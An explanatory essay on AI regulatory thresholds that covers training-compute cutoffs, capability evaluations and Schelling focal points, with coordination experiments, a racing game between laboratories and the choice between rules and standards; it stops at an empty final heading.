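# Compute Thresholds and Capability Levels as Focal Points in AI Regulation

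## Training compute, capability tests and what a threshold does

Governments and AI companies use thresholds to decide which AI models need extra care. One kind, a compute cutoff, is a fixed amount of training computation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting duties at 10^26. Another kind, a capability level, describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and attaches safeguards to it. The best-known capability levels are in the companies' own safety policies.

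Risk rises gradually with training compute, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations is hardly riskier than one trained with 0.9 × 10^25. Dangerous capabilities also increase gradually, so capability levels have the same problem. A threshold may still be useful if everyone expects everyone else to treat it as the line. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. People converge on it without any agreement because it stands out and each expects the others to choose it. Whether compute cutoffs and capability levels can serve as focal points depends partly on what they measure, who can check the measurement, and what happens to a developer whose model crosses the threshold.

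### Counting operations

Training a large language model means adjusting its parameters, a very long list of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part, so training compute is usually measured in FLOP.

Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easily confused with FLOP. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. One such chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25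 FLOP. Developers get there in weeks or months by running thousands of chips at once.

Professionals confuse total operations with operations per second. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) described training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second". Read literally, a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP/s would cover only a machine built from about ten billion Nvidia H100 chips. The distinction also matters legally, because the 2023 US executive order set one threshold for the total operations used in a training run and another for the speed of a computing cluster.

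Developers can estimate the total in two ways, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either. One is to work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used this method in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* to estimate the cost of training at the cutoffs. On H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, and adding 50% for bugs and failed runs, Clark estimated about $10 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26. Those are 2024 prices, and computation has been getting cheaper.

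The other method needs no knowledge of the hardware. For an ordinary large language model,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another four.

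Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta published the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is also the figure Meta gives. That is nearly four times the EU cutoff and a little over a third of the US one. The same model was therefore above the line in Brussels and below it in Washington.

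The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only a fraction are used for each token, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice of counting only these active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters and 50 billion are active for each token, its compute total is one-twentieth of what it would be if all the parameters were counted.

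Neither method is exact. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 0.9 × 10^25 may be on either side of the threshold. This margin makes no difference for Llama, but it matters for models close to a cutoff, because the legal cutoff is more precise than any measurement of their compute.

### Which computation counts

The 3.8 × 10^25 figure covers only pretraining, the first of three stages at which a language model uses computation. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then makes the model usable, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. The third stage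 is inference, the computation used each time somebody runs the finished model. One answer uses very little computation compared with a training run, but the answers given to hundreds of millions of users can together use far more than training did. Developers can also let a model work longer on each question, which improves its answers without changing its parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this practice as widespread among developers.

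A published figure for training compute usually covers only the final pretraining run, but the legal thresholds include more. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 and, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. For the EU's total, which is also cumulative, the European Commission wants providers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, even computation used to generate training examples that the developer then discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The EU total excludes safety testing and failed experiments that contributed only knowledge. When a developer uses distillation, training one model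 on the outputs of another, the total also excludes the computation that went into the parent model.

The count of training compute excludes inference for users in both places. Inference inside the laboratory is harder to classify, because reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation both consist largely of a model producing answers. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for governance depend heavily on whether inference grows during deployment or as part of training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine possible loopholes in laws based on training compute, including fine-tuning, distillation and inference.

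Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators measure pretraining compute alone instead of using the wider count. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that downstream developers fine-tune the same model so often that constant recounting would be a burden. They also cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and they proposed testing models to catch that improvement. The point about burden still looks right, but the 1% figure dates from when reinforcement learning was a small finishing step, and it is a poor guide to models that get much of their skill from that stage.

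### Why more compute has meant more capability

A model with more parameters can store more patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn; by the formula above, both require more compute. Researchers first measure the benefit as loss, the size of the model's errors in predicting text. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute rises. This relationship is called a scaling law, but it is only a pattern that fits past data well and may not continue to hold. Models that predict text better also tend to be more capable, since guessing the next word of a proof or a program well requires some grasp of mathematics or code. But ability improves less evenly than loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance rose well above chance only at around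 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a near miss. Post-training further weakens the link between loss and ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

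### How a capability test works

If training compute is only an indirect sign of what a model can do, the obvious alternative is to test the model directly. Testers give it a set of tasks and score the results, and then someone has to judge what the score implies about the harm the model could cause.

The first two steps can be quite mechanical. MMLU, a well-known benchmark (a fixed, shared set of tasks), consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so blind guessing earns 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Models cannot legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Once models approach that ceiling, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and developers stop reporting it.

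An MMLU score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, however. Tests for dangerous abilities are designed to measure something closer to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulated biological attack in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps, some with access to a model and some without. The test measures how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 5 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate is more than twice as high with the model, but groups this small could easily differ by that much through chance. A larger trial would settle whether the effect is real, but it would cost more and take longer.

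Capability tests require judgement even when the statistics are good. Developers specify in advance which abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. A trial tests a narrower, harmless stand-in, so an expert has to decide whether success at it implies success at the real task. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, so Heim and Koessler want evaluators to apply fine-tuning and other enhancements before they conclude that a model is weak. Two competent teams testing the same model are therefore much more likely to disagree about whether it has reached a capability level than about whether its training took 10^25 FLOP.

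### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute and capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may increase the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage.

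Training compute helps predict a model's capability, and capability helps predict risk. Risk also depends on who wants to do harm, whether they can get access to the model and how well society has prepared. A capability threshold is closer to what people care about than a compute threshold, and a risk threshold is closer still, but capability is harder to measure than compute, and risk is harder again. A developer can estimate compute before training begins but can test capability only once the model is at least partly trained. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to settle decisions.

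They therefore give each kind of threshold a different role. A compute threshold should be a first filter for picking out models that need closer attention, and never the sole basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead. Capability levels should be the main trigger for additional safety measures. For now, risk thresholds should inform decisions only indirectly, by helping to set the capability levels. To set a level this way, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps the ways a model could lead to harm, and then estimates how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed that limit. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was, which can lead to a capability level that is too low.

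This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on a risk estimate that the authors distrust. A capability level derived from an unreliable estimate is not obviously better founded than one that experts simply picked. The derivation does provide a stated reason for the level, which outsiders can examine and dispute.

### What crossing a line sets off

The lightest consequence of crossing a threshold is that the developer has to tell a regulator that the model exists. A duty to test the model is heavier. The next level is a duty to adopt safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model or limits on who may use it. The heaviest consequence is prohibition, either outright or until adequate safeguards are in place.

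A single threshold can trigger several of these consequences. A provider that crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may argue in its notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones despite its training compute, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Company policies generally impose some of the heavier consequences, requiring the developer to add safeguards or pause when a model reaches a capability level.

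Heim and Koessler conclude from this that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. Every threshold will cover some models that pose no serious risk (over-inclusion) and miss some that do (under-inclusion). If crossing the threshold only requires a notification, over-inclusion means some extra paperwork for the developer and some extra reading for the regulator. But if crossing it triggers a prohibition, over-inclusion keeps a harmless and perhaps valuable model from everyone who would have used it, and gives its developer a strong reason to contest the threshold or engineer a way around it.

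## What makes a line a focal point

A developer that could contest a threshold or work around it may still keep to it if it expects its rivals to do so and thinks they expect the same of it. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960) explained how such expectations can form, even between people who cannot talk or do not trust each other.

### Meeting in New York

In Schelling's best-known puzzle, two people must meet in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. They cannot communicate, and each knows that the other has the same instructions. More than half of the people Schelling asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He had asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might have chosen another spot.

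Each person will go wherever they expect the other to go, which depends on where the other expects them to go, and so on without end, so prediction alone does not solve the puzzle. The regress stops only if some feature of the situation stands out to both people and each is confident that the other has noticed it too. That feature gives them a focal point. A focal point needs no other merit, because any answer is correct if enough people give it. When Schelling asked people to match a partner on heads or tails, 36 of 42 chose heads. When he asked for any positive number, two-fifths chose 1.

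An option that stands out is not a focal point if other options stand out just as much. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads each chose a different one.

Governments and AI companies want different things, so their problem is harder than that of two people looking for each other. Schelling called this kind of problem tacit bargaining when the parties cannot communicate fully. In one puzzle, two people each wrote down a claim to part of $100, and both got nothing if their claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50. In another, someone had found $16, and a respected mediator suggested that the owner get $11 and the finder $5. All 15 people who answered went along with it, including the finders. A party who dislikes the obvious answer often accepts it anyway, because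 no other answer is nearly as likely to be matched.

Schelling thought focal points also influence people who can talk to each other. Long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in equal shares, or in whatever the parties agreed last time. Countries contributing to UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, considered many formulas and settled on 1% of gross national product. He also thought much of the skill in bargaining lies in framing the problem beforehand, since the framing determines which answer looks obvious. In the same way, whoever chooses the unit for training compute influences the cutoff, because 10^26 operations is a round number but the same amount of work expressed in chip-hours or dollars would not be.

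One of Schelling's puzzles bears on whether a crude line coordinates people better than a nuanced one. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without discussing it, and most chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, which were arguably relevant to a fair division, most people split the tax in half. The extra information made it harder to recognise the proportional split as the one the other person would choose.

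### Rivers, round numbers and "no gas"

Schelling was mainly interested in how enemies limit a war without negotiating. In his map puzzle, two commanders each want as much territory as possible without a fight, and each must order troops to a line without knowing the other's orders. Most people on both sides drew their line along the river, while the 15 who ignored the river drew 14 different lines.

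A river also gives retreating troops a place to stop. They can expect the enemy to expect a stand there, because they would have no particular reason to stop a mile further on. Schelling made the same point about percentages. A negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can hold firm, but one who comes down to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. Even an arbitrary stopping place can be defended on the grounds that there is no obvious alternative.

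Schelling concluded that tacit limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives. Japan used poison gas against Chinese troops in the Second World War, but Germany, Britain and the United States did not use it against each other in battle, under a largely unspoken agreement. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Several partial limits might have made sense, and some might have been fairer to one side, but "no gas" was almost the only rule that each side could guess the other would recognise. In Korea, the combatants observed a limit between atomic and all other weapons. A limit on the size of atomic bombs would have been much harder to establish. American help to the French in Indochina included equipment but not troops. Schelling accepted an economist's possible objection that equipment and manpower are interchangeable, but thought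 that such a limit gets its authority from the expectation that both sides will observe it.

Such limits can weaken before anyone breaks them. Schelling wrote that the United States could erode the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons by treating nuclear explosives as ordinary tools, such as for moving earth on construction projects, and could strengthen it by negotiating over a test ban. He expected the first use of nuclear weapons in war to weaken the distinction much more, since neither side could rely on it in the next war.

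By this account, a compute cutoff looks unpromising as a focal point. Training compute is a continuum, and Schelling said that limits of this sort have to be qualitative. A cutoff stands out mainly by being a round number, and people do gravitate to round numbers. When Schelling asked 41 people to try to name the same sum of money as each other, 38 wrote a power of ten, but only 12 wrote $1,000,000. Roundness narrows the choice to a few candidates, and people need something else, usually precedent, to settle on one.

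Capability levels are often worded as matters of degree, even though they look more like differences of kind than compute thresholds do. "No help with biological weapons" would resemble "no gas", but "real help to a novice" is closer to "some gas", because two honest people can disagree about how much help counts as real.

### Conventions, commitments and tripwires

A focal point is easy to confuse with a convention. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a convention as a regularity that people follow in a recurring situation because they expect others to follow it, where another would have worked as well. Driving on the left in Britain is an example. Conventions build up over time, but strangers can find a focal point the first time they face a problem. The two are connected because precedent makes an option stand out. A cutoff may begin as a salient number and become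 a convention after several legislatures copy it.

A commitment changes the later options of the person who makes it, or the payoffs from those options. In one of Schelling's games, two players prefer different agreements, but each would rather accept either one than have no agreement. The first player to commit to their preferred agreement gets it, because the other player's best response is to accept. A focal point changes only what people expect, not their options or payoffs.

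A tripwire attaches a response to an event in advance. The usual Cold War example is the American garrison in West Berlin, which was too small to stop a Soviet attack but would have brought the United States into the war. A legal cutoff is a tripwire because crossing it triggers duties, and a company that publishes a promise to pause at a capability level is at least trying to commit itself. Neither the duties nor the promise makes the line a focal point. The EU's cutoff, for example, would still oblige a provider to notify the Commission even if nobody outside Europe paid attention to it.

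### What the experiments found

Schelling's samples were small, and he described them as unscientific. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran a more careful test in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They asked two groups the same open-ended questions. The 88 people in one group could answer however they liked, and the 90 in the other earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answers.

When asked for a day of the year, about 6% of people answering freely named 25 December, compared with 44% of those trying to match. Roses made up 35% of the flowers named by the free group and 67% of those named by the matching group. The most popular number was 7 in the free group, with 11%, but 1 in the matching group, with 40%, the same share as in Schelling's sample. The most popular colour changed from blue to red. People in the matching group were therefore looking for an answer that others would also find,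 and many gave up their own favourite to do it. Even so, two of them would both have named 25 December only about one time in five, which is far better than picking dates at random but not reliable.

The players in that experiment did not care which answer they matched on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) examined what happens when players prefer different answers. In an unpaid version, participants imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student and choosing between the Sears Tower, then the city's most famous building, and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When both players would get $100 for matching at either building, 90% chose the Sears Tower. When one player would get an extra dollar for matching at the Sears Tower and the other an extra dollar for matching at the AT&T Building, the share choosing the Sears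 Tower fell to about 60%.

Crawford and colleagues describe the paid version in a web appendix. The researchers anonymously paired people in a class and asked each to choose X or Y. A pair won money only if their choices matched. X was the more salient label. The second column below gives the prizes for matching on X, with player 1's first. In the unequal games, the two players' prizes were swapped if they matched on Y.

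| Game | Prizes for both choosing X | Player 1 choosing X | Player 2 choosing X | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| Slightly unequal | $5, $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| Moderately unequal | $5, $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| Very unequal | $5, $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents made the players worse at coordinating than chance, since two people tossing coins would match half the time. Players mismatched because most chose the option that favoured their partner when the difference was ten cents, and most chose the one that favoured themselves when it was a dollar or more.

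Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal by supposing that many players expect their opponent to act on instinct and slightly favour the opponent's own larger prize. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 has a 52% chance of choosing X for that reason. In the ten-cent game, X is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 to player 1, and Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45, so player 1 chooses X. When matching on Y pays player 1 $6, Y is worth $2.88, so player 1 chooses Y.

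Schelling's own results already showed signs of the problem. He tried heads or tails with prizes of $3 and $2, so that one player did better on heads and the other on tails. As he reported, most players still chose heads, but the majority was smaller than with equal prizes. If his respondents were paired at random, they would match about 76% of the time with equal prizes and 58% with unequal ones.

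Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes increased coordination on the salient label when players' payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. High stakes alone may therefore not be enough to make AI companies converge on a common line.

Having too many prominent options can also make coordination harder. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) paid students $5 for matching a partner on one of three names. When the names were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When Abraham Lincoln and George Washington replaced the two obscure presidents, only 22% chose Tianjin, and most students split between the two presidents. The students could see that Tianjin was different, since 80% of another group picked it when told to look for the odd one out.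 A second well-known compute cutoff could weaken the first in a similar way, although legislators have more time to think than the students did.

In all of these experiments, players choose once, without communicating, and never meet again. AI companies, however, can publish policies, talk to regulators and watch what their competitors do. The results therefore suggest that a salient number will not settle a conflict of interest by itself, but they are weaker evidence that companies will fail to agree.

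### A game between two laboratories

Suppose laboratories A and B must each decide whether to delay a large training run until its safeguards are ready (restrain) or start it immediately (race). The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Both restraining and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and both laboratories prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

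Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B restrains. Restraint gives A an expected payoff of 4p, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p. Restraint is better only if

4p > 2 + p, that is, p > 2/3.

A laboratory that thinks its rival is equally likely to show restraint or race expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. Both laboratories can end up racing even though they would prefer mutual restraint.

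A focal point can help by raising p above two-thirds. It also settles what restraint means. Suppose A is 90% sure that B wants to restrain but only 60% sure that B has the same cutoff in mind, and a B with a looser cutoff would do what A regards as racing. The probability that B does what A regards as restraint is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is below two-thirds. If both know that there is only one serious candidate for the cutoff, the probability returns to 0.9, even though the laboratories' goodwill has not changed.

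The problem gets harder with more laboratories. If even one laboratory racing leaves those that restrain with nothing, a laboratory with five rivals needs at least a two-thirds chance that all five will restrain for its own restraint to be worthwhile. If the rivals decide independently, it has to be about 92% confident that each one will restrain.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing gives A 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint would be better only if 4p > 2 + 3p, which requires p to be greater than 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling analysed a game with the same structure and concluded that the players need trust or enforceable promises, but a more conspicuous line provides neither.

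Enforcement can make expectations matter again. If a regulator fines any laboratory that races an amount f, measured in the same units as the payoffs, restraint is better for A when p > 2 − f. A fine above 2 makes restraint best whatever the other laboratory does. With a fine of 1.5, a laboratory does better to show restraint if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A moderate penalty combined with a well-known line can therefore work even when neither would be enough alone.

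Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose the laboratories face this choice repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. By racing first, A gains one extra unit now but loses two in every later round. A has no reason to race if it values each round at least one-third as much as the one before. This assumes B always notices a breach. If B notices only one breach in four, A must value each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. Schelling suggested breaking a large exchange into small ones, so that nobody has much to lose by going first. For laboratories, this might mean taking a series of modest, checkable steps before any pause that requires a large sacrifice.

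The case for thresholds as focal points depends heavily on whether the payoff for racing alone is closer to 3 or 5. A company that fears what a system built in a hurry might do, or what the public would do to the industry after an accident, may put it at 3. A company that thinks a few months' lead could win the market may put it at 5. The two companies could also disagree about which game they are in, in which case the first cannot safely hold back even if the second promises to.

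### Laws as signposts

The legal scholar Richard McAdams applied Schelling's idea to law. He argues that law affects behaviour by creating focal points, as well as through sanctions and respect for authority. Two drivers approaching a junction would each rather go first, but both want to avoid a crash. Each can tell from a yield sign what to do and what the other will expect. Most drivers would obey the sign even with no police officer in sight, because ignoring it risks a collision. Even a driver who thinks the sign faces the wrong road has this reason to obey it.

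McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler tested the idea with a game in which both players wanted to avoid a clash but each wanted the other to back down. Players were more likely to reach an outcome if a third party's message pointed to it, even when the message came from a spinner. Schelling had imagined a similar case, in which a sign in a department store suggests that separated couples meet at the information booth. Shoppers can follow the sign without thinking the booth is a good place to meet, as long as they see that the sign is prominent and that there isn't another one.

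Statutes have advantages as focal points because they are public, they come from a body that everyone already watches, and companies' lawyers read them. On McAdams's theory, a compute cutoff might influence companies beyond the reach of its penalties, including foreign ones. That influence is hard to measure, because a company that complies may just fear a fine. The theory also applies only where people have some interest in coordinating, so in the version of the game where the lone racer gets 5, a law with no penalty would change nothing.

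### Schelling fences

People can gradually abandon a line they coordinate on today by making small exceptions, each of them reasonable. The writer Scott Alexander uses the term "Schelling fence" for an arbitrary point on a slippery slope that people commit in advance to defend.

His main illustration is a pacifist Gandhi who is offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. One pill seems harmless, and the money could save lives, but a slightly less pacifist Gandhi then decides whether to take the next one. If every version of him is comfortable with a successor who is 5% more murderous, he eventually becomes someone the original Gandhi would have found appalling. His best plan is to stop at a fixed number, say five pills, and to arrange beforehand for a friend to destroy his most valued possessions if he takes a sixth. Five has no special merit over four or six,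 but committing to it protects him because he must then choose between five pills and no limit at all, rather than between five and six, when he would choose six.

The same reasoning applies to groups. Alexander imagines a country where 51 small religions each have 1% of the population, and the other 49% are atheists who would like to ban all of them. The followers of each religion might not mind a ban on another religion they dislike, but after three bans the remaining believers are outnumbered. They would have done better to defend every religion from the start, because "no bans" was the one position they could all identify without a long negotiation. Companies and governments that each want one exemption from a cutoff face a milder version of this problem. Any single exemption may be sensible, but each makes it less clear what the other companies and governments are still defending.

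An exception starts a slippery slope only if it makes people less willing or able to resist the next one. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without moving to general censorship, presumably because that exception has itself become a recognisable stopping place.

Holding a fixed line also has a drawback, which is that a misplaced line becomes hard to correct. *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, from the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people who support a modest change vote against it because they fear it will lead to a larger one. A compute cutoff that no longer tracks risk could survive in the same way, if regulators who know it is in the wrong place refuse to move it for fear that they will have to keep moving it. Whether keeping the arbitrary line is better depends on whether, in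 the given case, further retreat would do more harm than the misplaced line does.

### A test for any threshold

Four questions help to judge whether a compute cutoff or capability level can work as a focal point.

1. Is the line salient to all the parties? Each must know where it is and expect the others to know, and no rival line should be equally prominent.
2. Can the parties observe compliance? If they cannot, suspicion lowers the estimate of p, and nobody can punish a breach reliably.
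3. Do the parties want to match? If each would rather cross while the others hold back, the line needs penalties or repeated dealings behind it.
4. Is there an obvious next stopping place if the line falls?

On the fourth question, Schelling thought that a limit gains authority when nobody is confident of finding another, because breaking it then puts all limits at risk. An obvious fallback makes a breach less frightening, and so makes the first line easier to abandon, but it also gives the parties another limit to agree on if the first fails. Powers of ten provide fallbacks automatically, since parties that give up 10^25 can move to 10^26 and then to 10^27.

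## Bright lines against case-by-case standards

A legislature that wants AI companies to converge on a limit can fix it in advance or let a regulator or court judge each case. Lawyers call a requirement fixed in advance, such as a speed limit, a rule. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", gets its exact content only when someone applies it. The EU's cutoff of 10^25 operations is a rule. A duty to take reasonable care that a model does not help anyone build a biological weapon would be a standard, because the model's developer could not be sure how much care was reasonable until a regulator or court ruled on it.

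### What rules and standards cost

The best-known economic comparison of rules and standards is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. The legislature does this for a rule before anyone acts, whereas under a standard people have to guess and an official decides afterwards. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write but less to use.

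Suppose a rule costs 10 to write and 0.1 each time it is applied, while a standard costs 2 to write and 1 each time. After n uses, the rule has cost 10 + 0.1n and the standard 2 + n. These are equal when 0.9n = 8, or n ≈ 8.9, so the rule is cheaper from the ninth use onwards.

| Uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 3 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 9 | 10.9 | 11 |
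| 20 | 12 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 1,002 |

A speed limit reaches its ninth use almost at once, and the savings then grow with every driver. Frontier AI has far fewer cases. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as three American companies with a clear lead, and lists only a few others that build frontier models. If these companies apply a cutoff 20 times before it needs rewriting, the rule saves 10 units. At $100,000 a unit, that is $1 million, or about 1% of Clark's cost estimate for a single training run at 10^26 operations.

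The rule could also end up costing more than the standard. A legislature that wants to put the line in the right place has to find out where the danger begins. If that research raises the cost of writing the rule from 10 to 100, the rule needs about 109 uses to break even with the standard. Picking a round number is much cheaper but leads to more mistakes. If the rule's mistakes cost at least 0.9 more per use than the standard's, the rule never becomes cheaper than the standard.

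Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A cutoff that varied with the training method, the data and the developer's security would still be a rule, while "take reasonable care" is a standard, though a simple one. A critic who finds 10^25 too crude can therefore ask for a more detailed rule instead of a standard. The detailed rule would misclassify fewer models, but it would be harder to recognise as the obvious common line.

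Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, and this argument for rules is more useful here. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and cannot recall a model once it has published the parameters, so a ruling after release may come too late to prevent harm. A regulator can avoid this delay by applying a standard before release, but it then has wide discretion over who may release what. For frontier AI, the case for rules depends more on coordination, predictability and limits on official discretion than on saving administrative costs.

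### The argument for an arbitrary line

The coordination argument has four premises:

1. The parties gain from drawing the same line.
2. They will not agree on the right line in time.
3. A salient line makes their expectations converge.
4. The gain from convergence exceeds the cost of putting the line in the wrong place.

If all four are true, governments and companies should adopt a salient line and defend it, even if nobody can show it is better than a slightly higher or lower one.

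Whether companies gain from matching each other depends on how much a company would get by racing alone, as in the game between two laboratories. Governments gain from sharing a line because a company that sells in many places can comply once, and no government has to worry that developers will move somewhere laxer. But governments may want different lines because they fear different harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that current US state bills define catastrophe by high thresholds, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A line that suits US states may therefore be too high for the EU. Some governments may also want laxer rules than their neighbors in order to attract developers.

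A defender can reply that matching matters most for the risks on both lists, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a disaster in one country can spread to others. That is a good reply when governments worry about different risks. But a government that wants to undercut its neighbours would still need a penalty or some loss of trade to change its mind.

The claim that the parties will not agree in time has more support. CSIS found that the frameworks set similar duties for developers, who must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the risks, but differ on which models and companies those duties should cover. The disagreement over regulation has gone on for years. California's governor vetoed one bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024 and signed a lighter one in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar act that December. Legislators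 added mandatory outside evaluation to the California and New York bills and then removed it, while Illinois kept it. In April 2026, with these disputes still unresolved, Anthropic gave limited access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House began to reconsider its opposition to reviewing models before release.

One objection is that more time would not help much, because the parties do not know where the danger begins. A defender can accept this and say that it makes a placeholder more necessary. The risk is that the placeholder becomes permanent if the law lacks a workable procedure for updating it.

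The evidence that a salient line makes expectations converge is mixed. In the experiments on salience, a prominent label coordinated people well when they had no reason to prefer different answers, but much less well when they did. Besides their spinner game, McAdams and Nadler report two experiments that held sanctions and the law's legitimacy constant. They argue in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2024) that the law's focal effect works in addition to both. Most of this research involves disputes among a few people who could lose only to each other. Climate economists have directly studied the different situation of many companies or countries facing a shared danger.

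### Groups that know where the danger is

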